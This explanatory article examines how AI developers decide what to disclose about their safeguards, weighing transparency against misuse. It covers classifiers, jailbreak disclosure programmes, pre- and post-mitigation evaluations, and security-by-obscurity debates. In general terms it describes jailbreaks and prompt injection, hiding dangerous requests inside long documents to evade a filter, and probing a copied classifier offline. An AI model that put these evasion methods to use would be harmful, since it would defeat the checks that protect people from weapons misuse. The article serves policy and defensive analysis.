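# Public Scrutiny of AI Models and the Withholding of Safety Information to Prevent Misuse

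## What developers disclose about their models, and what they hold back

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, add safeguards against misuse, and publish reports on both. The reports omit details, some of which would help users get past the safeguards. Those same details would often help researchers, journalists and regulators check whether the safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. It defines the trade-off as the tension between the accountability, trust and collaboration that openness brings and the protection that secrecy provides against people who would use the knowledge to do harm.

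Developers already withhold parts of their threat models (accounts of how an attacker might proceed) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As misuse grows, they are expected to publish less about some risks so that people can't use the details to break safeguards.

Openness can conflict with interests besides security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also lists privacy, trade secrets, freedom from compelled speech, and the delay that reporting duties can cause. A developer may withhold information for several of these reasons at once.

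### How developers protect a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help once people can use it. Anthropic names four kinds of safeguard for its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026: safety training, safety classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training changes the model itself. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them.

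A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It typically gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a precaution it calls the safety margin. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, but it does not give a figure.

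When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a weaker Claude model instead of being refused. This is called fallback. At first, the company sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, used them to produce new training data, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

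Developers can limit who gets which version of a model. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to vetted partners defending critical software. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for its Astra model, opening the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. Developers also monitor for misuse by having staff and automated tools check past use for patterns of abuse, and can then cut off the users responsible.

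Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. One project it cites collected over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other outside participants. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Because safeguards can fail, publishing their details carries more risk.

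All this applies to models that the developer runs on its own computers. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

### The information at stake

Most of what developers disclose appears in a system card, the report they publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The older term "model card" often means the same thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, and the company corrected it twice in the first three weeks. OpenAI's (2026) card for GPT-6 Astra also lists later changes.

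The most familiar disclosures are capability scores, which are results on tests of coding, mathematics, biology or computer hacking. A single score can mislead when the ability is dangerous, so developers may test a model twice, once without its safeguards (a pre-mitigation evaluation) and once with them (a post-mitigation evaluation). The first result indicates what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed, and the difference between the two indicates how much of the ability the safeguards block. On hacking tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed far better than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers redirect such requests to Opus 4.8.

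Pre-mitigation testing often needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the training to refuse. Anthropic used one to study chemical weapons. Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model, three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. A separate group of specialists probed the model directly and rated its help at or near the level of a specialist. The card describes the model's strengths in general terms, such as choosing among candidate agents, and lists its weaknesses, including arithmetic errors and faulty molecular notation. Its account of the chemical results names no agent and reproduces no prompt. Readers learn roughly how dangerous the model is without seeing its answers, but they can't check the grading.

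Developers also publish some information about how their safeguards are designed. In July 2026 Anthropic set out which hacking-related requests its classifiers should stop, sorting requests into four groups that range from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to benign ones, such as fixing known bugs. Security professionals can see from the list which work Fable 5 will probably refuse, but it does not state how often the classifiers work as intended.

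Filter thresholds and the prompts used in red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, are more sensitive. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a standard form of system card, recommends sharing these details, and instructions for bypassing safeguards, only through trusted channels.

It is harder to decide whether known weaknesses should be disclosed, because their value to an attacker depends on whether the developer has fixed them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The disclosure came about four months after the gap closed.

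Developers also keep records of misuse, including logs, complaints, incident reports and files on people they have caught. Bengio and colleagues note that more developers now regularly publish details of cyber threats. The underlying records stay inside the company, and they contain users' private data and clues to what the company's monitoring can detect.

Some gaps in these documents are unrelated to misuse. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's two models as undisclosed, and these details would also interest competitors. In the public version of a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had removed some passages because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to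 justify it. Readers cannot tell from that statement alone which reason applies to a particular gap. The contents page of the company's February 2026 risk report shows that Anthropic removed one entire appendix, including its title.

Elsewhere, the documentation is thin or missing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often consist of general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures observed. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public model card, and only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. The paper stresses that a missing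 document does not prove that safeguards are missing, but outsiders are left unable to tell deliberate secrecy from neglect.

### Who wants it

The main reason to distinguish between audiences is that attackers can read anything a developer tells the public. Audiences also differ in what information they need and what they can promise in return.

Members of the public mostly need to know whether a product is safe enough to use and whether its maker keeps its promises. They have the system card, the company's announcements and the product itself. Journalists start from the same material and add interviews. They can also draw attention to a disclosure deep in a long document, as The Next Web did with the contractors' chats.

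Independent researchers who want to repeat a developer's tests or design better ones usually have what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access: they can send requests to the model and read its answers, but they can't see its internal workings. They can also report what they find. For example, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in the summer of 2026, it opened a program for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks.

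Evaluators under contract with a developer see more than the public does. With gray-box access, they see some of what happens inside the model, such as its intermediate reasoning, and with white-box access they see everything, including the weights. Documents can matter as much as access to the model. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it used a version with five passages that are not in the public one. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

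Governments need to judge threats to national security and enforce any laws that exist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Fable 5's safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute tried to break them before release. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

Business customers that build software on a model need to know when a filter will interrupt their work and what happens next. Anthropic's main interface for developers returns a category explaining why each blocked request was stopped, and customers can choose whether a weaker model should answer instead. A hospital or a chemical supplier may also want evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them.

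### An example: a chatbot with a chemistry filter

A hypothetical company runs a general chatbot trained to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. A safety classifier scores every request from 0 to 1 for danger, and requests at or above a set threshold go to an older, weaker model. The company has tested the chatbot on 100 dangerous questions and a large set of ordinary chemistry homework. It now has to decide which of five facts to include in its system card.

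| Fact about the chatbot | What a researcher could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards the model answers 70 of the 100 dangerous questions usefully; with them, 2 | Judge how dangerous the underlying model is and how much the safeguards stop | Conclude that the model is worth attacking, though not how |
| The filter blocks 4 in 100 harmless homework questions | Estimate the cost to students and chemists, and compare rival products | Guess how cautiously the company has set the filter |
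| The filter blocks at a score of 0.6 | With access to the filter, rerun the tests at other settings and see what each lets through | Work out how far to disguise a request, if the scores are visible or easy to estimate |
| The exact wording of the 100 questions | Check that the questions are realistic and put them to later models | See which topics the testers covered, and try the ones they missed |
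| The filter misses more requests when they sit inside long documents | Confirm the flaw, and later confirm the repair | Use the flaw until the company repairs it |

Even disclosing that the filter exists could help an attacker. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) found for another type of attack that knowing whether a model has a defence can sometimes be enough to weaken it.

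The entries depend on how much detail the company discloses and when. Saying that "the filter has trouble with some formats" gives an attacker less than naming "long documents", but it also gives a researcher less to check. Once the company has repaired the flaw, the last fact is much less useful to an attacker but still useful to a researcher. This is why security specialists practise coordinated disclosure, telling the maker about a flaw first and the public later. The threshold, however, stays useful to an attacker for as long as the company keeps the setting.

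### GPT-2 and the language of "responsible disclosure"

AI developers took much of their vocabulary for disclosure decisions from computer security, and a dispute in 2019 did a lot to bring it in. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English prose, but withheld the trained weights of its larger versions at first because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, "responsible disclosure" meant reporting a software flaw to the maker before telling the public.

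Critics of GPT-2's delayed release also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of the model and published it to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while GPT-2's lasted several. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code and later the full weights so that others could study the threat and build detectors. The team argued that malicious actors would easily build such models anyway, that defenders need to know the attack, and that "security through obscurity", relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, fails. Cryptographers have long known a version of this last objection as Kerckhoffs's principle. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce,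 first objected that such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published one, he argued that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe caution against assuming that conclusions about software flaws hold for AI research. GPT-2 also differs from the 2026 cases because OpenAI was withholding the model itself in 2019, and anyone who obtained the weights had the whole capability. Users of Fable 5 or Astra already have access to the model, and the developer withholds information about its safeguards.

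## The case for withholding details of safeguards and weaknesses

Supporters of withholding argue that an attacker needs only one way past a model's safeguards. The developer already knows how those safeguards work, so publishing the details improves its defences only if outsiders send back something useful. They also argue that a developer can publish more later but can't recall details that people have copied.

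The legal scholar Peter Swire compared military secrecy with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise his argument, an army is unlikely to publish where it has laid land mines because it has little to learn from outsiders. Publishing software code, he argued, helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of them improve the code.

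Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list factors that someone can estimate one at a time to decide which comparison fits a given case. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. For AI research papers, they tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", more often than in computer security. The same factors apply to what a developer says about its own safeguards. For example, the hypothetical chatbot's chemistry filter misses more dangerous requests when they sit inside long documents, and the company has to decide whether to disclose this.

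### What attackers gain

Publication does little harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A company gives away little by admitting a chatbot flaw that anyone who pastes requests into long documents would notice within an afternoon, but it gives away a lot if specialists needed months to find the flaw.

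Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many attackers lack the experts a state may have who can find a flaw unaided.

Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that they had seen extremists on the messaging app Telegram swapping prompts and "coordinating strategies to extract desired responses from chatbots". Such sharing weakens the case for secrecy when one attacker has already found the flaw, but it also means that a published detail can reach people who would never read a system card.

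The harm also depends on whether attackers come across the knowledge, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. In January 2025, Google described attempts to misuse its Gemini chatbot. Computer Weekly reported that one advanced hacking group had copied publicly available prompts into Gemini, and TechTarget reported that attempts to get past its safeguards with basic public jailbreaks failed. Some skilled attackers evidently do try published techniques, but they gain little from ones that no longer work.

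Knowledge used for defense can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a fake-news generator whose makers also built a detector. When the team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those it missed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason not to make a detector freely available. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's safety classifier. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test reworded requests without alerting the company, then submit only the ones that passed. A written description of the classifier would be much less useful for this.

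A detail that looks harmless today may become useful for misuse later. One objection to withholding GPT-2 was that its output was too hard to control for use in automated disinformation, but later research began to make such output easier to control. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging research by the methods it could lead to.

### The "Goldilocks zone"

These factors imply that publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

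Suppose 100 people want the chatbot's help with chemical weapons. Five could find the long-document flaw themselves, 35 could exploit it only if someone explained it to them, and 60 couldn't exploit it even then. Publishing the flaw would let those 35 exploit it.

The size of the zone depends on what the company publishes. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could discover the knowledge themselves, so even very capable attackers gain from publication. At the other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, hackers' slang for novices who run other people's tools, in which the publication includes something that works with almost no skill. A general account of the chatbot's flaw would mostly help the 35, while a prompt that anyone could paste in would also help many of the 60. A developer might therefore describe a weakness in general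 terms but withhold the prompts that demonstrate it.

Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant movement, is a real example of attackers who needed teaching. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign jihadists visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Trained users also asked these foreign contacts for help when a model refused to answer.

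The commanders seem to fall in the zone, since they could use the techniques once someone had shown them how. But they learned from other militants, and the interviews don't show that anything a developer published helped them. Juelich also didn't assess whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already have the knowledge. A public warning is redundant if there is a single obvious way to misuse a system, though it is valuable when the system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed this one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders against AI misuse are sometimes large technology companies, which are well placed to find weaknesses themselves. The developer is the main defender of a hosted model. It may need outsiders to tell it about a flaw, but they can do that just as well in private.

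Publication may still help by prompting more people to look for a solution. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field's incentives lead researchers to pay less attention to defence than to attack. If so, a published weakness may lead to new attacks sooner than to repairs. The paper also considers the view that the imbalance is reasonable while researchers don't fully understand the main threats. Even if outsiders suggest a better filter for a hosted model, only the developer can install it.

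For disclosure to help defenders, there must also be a workable solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or could be removed by a superficial change, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Someone then has to spread the solution, which is easier when one organisation can impose it centrally than when many people each have to act.

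A net advantage to attackers or defenders matters more when the possible harm is greater. For example, a small net advantage to attackers matters more if the information concerns biological weapons than if it concerns spam.

### Software bugs, master keys and pathogens

Disclosure usually works well for software bugs. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find bugs on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts make a reasonable case for publishing a bug once the maker has had time to fix it.

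Master-key locks lack most of these advantages. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system. Building owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in his field.

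With pathogens, a solution may not exist. Research that explains how to make a virus doesn't necessarily help anyone make a vaccine, and HIV still has none. The case for publication would be stronger if scientists could develop an effective treatment in reasonable time. Publishing nuclear engineering research favours attackers even more, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

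Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software bugs because it often exploits social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People reasonably treat a familiar voice as evidence of identity, and no software update can change that habit. This argument applies less directly to the details of a chatbot's safeguards, because the weakness is in a product its maker can change.

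### Applying the framework to a jailbreak

As with a software bug, the developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak centrally. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It had the fix ready within three weeks, and users didn't have to install anything. However, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Publishing a technique helps attackers much less once such a fix is in place, which favours disclosure.

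The underlying weakness is harder to remove. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It added in its later announcement of the fix that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

A technical explanation comes from work on prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by separating commands from data, so that the database never treats a user's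 text as a command.

A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. He also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. Rewording is also a problem for filters against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that data rather than a programmer's logic shapes machine learning systems in general, so their flaws are often harder to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit.

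Even if developers can't remove the weakness, they can make it harder to exploit. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using a tool it built to combine known jailbreak methods. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this tool would probably cost more than $14,000.

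Publishing an attack lets later attackers skip the search for it, at least until the developer responds. FAR.AI itself withheld some attacks. Anthropic applies the same logic in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if a jailbreak has no near-term fix. In the same document, the company endorses the security community's view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

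Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google left them out of the bug bounty described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence.

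Both authors still agree that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. The case for withholding is strongest then, because attackers could use the technique immediately and the developer could learn of it just as well in private. After the fix, the case depends on how easily attackers can turn the blocked technique into a new one that works. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute have welcomed programmes for reporting ways past AI safeguards, but the questions they left open include how public those programmes should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

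### Model cards and child safety

A document that shows attackers which model to choose can help them even if it describes no technique. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a July 2026 position paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, applies this argument to child sexual abuse material. A model card that helps well-meaning users identify well-protected models also helps offenders find poorly protected ones. These offenders work together to get around safeguards, so one person's discovery can guide many others.

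Developers often can't fix a weakness for every user, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models that users run themselves. If a card reveals that such a model lacks a safeguard, the developer can improve the next version but can't repair the copies already in circulation. In this respect, these models are more like Blaze's locks than a hosted chatbot.

Even so, offenders may not need the card. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, and offenders can test a model directly. Researchers can't, because US law prohibits generating this material even for a safety test. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test stand-in concepts or avoid such testing altogether. A published account of a model's protections may therefore be more valuable to researchers than to offenders.

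Kale and colleagues treat how to design a card that is both safe and informative as an open problem, and they don't conclude that developers should keep these protections secret. They want lawmakers to require developers to disclose whether they filtered abuse material out of their training data. They also see value in writing the card, because it gives developers a natural point to check their safeguards. But they warn that without clear standards, companies may meet a disclosure requirement with statements too vague to be useful.

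### Objections to relying on the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that the framework covers only the effects of disclosure on deliberate misuse, and say it should be one input to a decision about publication norms. They list benefits it leaves out, including scientific progress, economic growth and greater civilian control of science. They also note that openness lets outsiders see some of what AI laboratories are working on, which they would need to know to hold the laboratories accountable. A finding that disclosure would help attackers more than defenders therefore doesn't settle whether to disclose.

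Publishing how often a chemistry filter blocks harmless homework questions might help an attacker slightly but still be worthwhile for students. Supporters of withholding can accept publishing these error rates while keeping secret the prompts that defeat the filter.

Accountability may also improve security over time, a benefit that is easy to miss when judging a single disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two of Anthropic's programmes for reporting jailbreaks. The programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires a confidentiality agreement. The newer programme, for hacking, is open to anyone and lets researchers publish after agreeing the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government acted against Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risks. If they are right, public attention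 led to a better way of finding flaws.

A more serious objection is that the developer usually has to apply the framework itself, and it has reasons to prefer secrecy. It must estimate how likely attackers are to find a flaw, how much harm the flaw could do and whether a fix will last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies often grade jailbreak reports against unpublished criteria, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation. They also cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could help people who sue the developer for negligence.

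Anthropic's rules for its weapons-related programme forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has resolved them. The framework could justify this ban if describing the old technique would help attackers develop new ones. The ban is harder to justify when it covers a bare statement that someone found a universal jailbreak and the company fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that such agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety.

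*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for "selective opacity". It recommends that researchers disclose when they have withheld something and give the basic reason, while keeping the content itself restricted. Supporters of withholding can usually accept this, since learning that a company has cut a passage about biological weapons doesn't tell an attacker how to get past the company's filter.

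## The case for publishing how safeguards work and how well they perform

Supporters of publication start from a rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even after the enemy has got hold of it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs included it among six principles for military ciphers. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "The enemy knows the system being used." A cipher's protection comes from its key, a secret value that users can replace if it leaks, so the rest of the system can be open for anyone to study.

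For a chatbot, the principle would mean building a chemistry filter that still works after every user has read a description of it. If a company thinks publishing a description would defeat its filter, supporters of publication consider the filter defective and doubt that secrecy will protect it for long.

### Why secrecy makes a poor main defence

Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, but they call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense correct". A company that installs the best protections available and then keeps the design secret may be harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what those protections are.

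Secrecy can create false confidence. If outsiders can't examine a safeguard, the company may hear of no flaws and conclude that there are none, though an attacker may still find one. During the dispute over the 2026 jailbreak report on Fable 5, the security researcher Katie Moussouris also criticised secrecy.

Keeping safeguards secret also excludes people who would find flaws in them. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The US standards agency NIST applies this idea when it chooses new encryption methods. It runs competitions over several rounds, requires a full public description of every candidate, and invites researchers to look for weaknesses. Companies then use the methods that withstand this scrutiny, sometimes in products whose wider designs they keep secret. An AI developer could similarly publish how one kind of classifier works without describing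 the rest of the system.

When outsiders report flaws privately, as supporters of withholding suggest, other developers learn nothing and the company can ignore the report. Hall and colleagues give the history of data anonymisation as an example. Organisations used to publish sensitive records with the names removed, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some researchers doubted this early on, with little effect. Practice changed after others publicly re-identified people in data released by companies such as AOL and Netflix. Researchers went on to develop differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating some of the risks of identification, and organisations became less willing to publish such data. Nobody could recall the records already published, however, which is a warning for supporters of openness.

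Openness doesn't improve security by itself. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who noted that open-source code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

Security engineers also publish what a system does not protect against. Hall and colleagues find less of this in AI research, which has concentrated on what a system can guarantee. If the hypothetical chatbot company tested its chemistry filter only in English, a hospital in Brazil would want to know that before relying on it, but an attacker would want to know it too. Hall and colleagues regard deciding what to tell whom as part of good practice, and they don't claim that developers should disclose every detail.

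Their last argument is that most users can't judge encryption or AI themselves, so they depend on specialists to check it. Many also can't avoid using it, because an employer or a government office has chosen it for them. Users rarely demand the information that specialists need, and companies have little incentive to volunteer it, so Hall and colleagues see a case for regulation.

### Where AI differs from other secure systems

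Hall and colleagues also list limits to the comparison with computer security. Engineers can usually describe a conventional program without revealing the private data it handles. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a full description may require data that the developer has no right to share.

Measurements raise a different problem, because developers train and adjust many AI systems to score well on a measure that stands in for the real goal. Once people know the measure, they can aim at it directly, and a good score then means less. Publishing how a filter scores requests may therefore weaken the filter, but leaving the measure out gives readers a seriously incomplete picture. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for details whose release makes a system less useful for its purpose. This is probably their most important concession, because it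 applies to the filters themselves.

It can also be unclear who should hear about a flaw. If a model has memorised private records, the developer, the owner of the records and the people described in them may all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict. Flaws may also be harder to repair. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security in this respect.

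On misuse, Hall and colleagues point to encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. Criminals use both, but security researchers have overwhelmingly defended them because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists. They accept that such judgements depend on context. The comparison also fits releasing a model better than disclosing a weak spot in its filter. A dissident can use Tor directly, but knowing about a weak spot helps a chatbot user only if someone repairs it or the user can work around it.

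### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models both with and without their safeguards and report both results.

Without its safeguards, the hypothetical chatbot gave useful answers to 70 of 100 dangerous questions, and with them it gave useful answers to 2. If the company published only the second result, readers couldn't tell whether the filter was good or the model was bad at chemistry. If it published only the first, they would know the model was dangerous but not whether the safeguards worked.

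The result without safeguards matters because an attacker may get past them by jailbreaking the model, stealing its weights, or fine-tuning it as a customer, which means training it further on their own examples. This result is approximate because testers may miss some of what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues treat the result with safeguards as a minimum estimate of the harm an attacker could do, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

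They set out four combinations:

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reliable | Probably safe, even if the developer publishes the weights |
| Low | Unreliable | Possibly safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| High | Reliable | Possibly safe as a restricted hosted service, if the weights stay secure |
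| High | Unreliable | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

To show how this works, Bowen and colleagues tested four then-current models. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a separate classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%.

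Readers would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o if they saw only the knowledge scores, and with the Claude and Gemini models if they saw only the refusals. Using limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, concluded that o1 seemed suitable for controlled access and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. The limits were arbitrary, and with only 39 requests, a rate of 10–15% means about four to six answers, so the results are better evidence for reporting both figures than for any verdict on the four models.

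Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, with detailed figures. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't state how often they still refused, and it gave no results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said that it refused more often than earlier models, but not how often. Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove, so customers and regulators most needed the results without them. Meta wrote a single sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and readers couldn't tell which version it had tested. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model.

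Practice has improved since then in at least one case, Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on hacking tests.

A company has good reason to test both whether a model has dangerous chemistry knowledge and whether it refuses chemistry questions. The company might object that refusals hardly matter if the model lacks that knowledge, but Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will probably rely on similar safeguards for its next model, which may have more of it. If the company doesn't publish the results, outsiders have to accept its description of them. Where publishing full results would be dangerous, Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed a set threshold, with the details going to a government body.

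Readers also need to know what a percentage measures. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test in which testers wrote prompts to produce forbidden images. In the model's thinking mode, 6,944 attempts produced 464 such images, of which the safeguards caught 406 and missed 58. OpenAI could truthfully report that 99.2% of attempts let no forbidden image through, or that the safeguards missed one forbidden image in eight. Readers can work out both figures because the card includes the counts.

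### Whether publishing capabilities speeds up development

Publishing test results could also do harm without helping any attacker. Impressive scores may attract money and talent to AI and leave less time to make it safe. But Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing what existing models can and can't do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it increases investment.

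He mainly argued that people respond better to a danger they understand. Developers and governments that know what current systems can do are more likely to notice when a system becomes dangerous. He also thought that faster progress on agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, might do little harm or even some good. People can read many of an agent's steps, which makes it easier to supervise than a larger model that reaches the same ability in ways nobody can follow. And if developers neglected agents for years, easy improvements would accumulate, and a later rush of investment could make them all at once.

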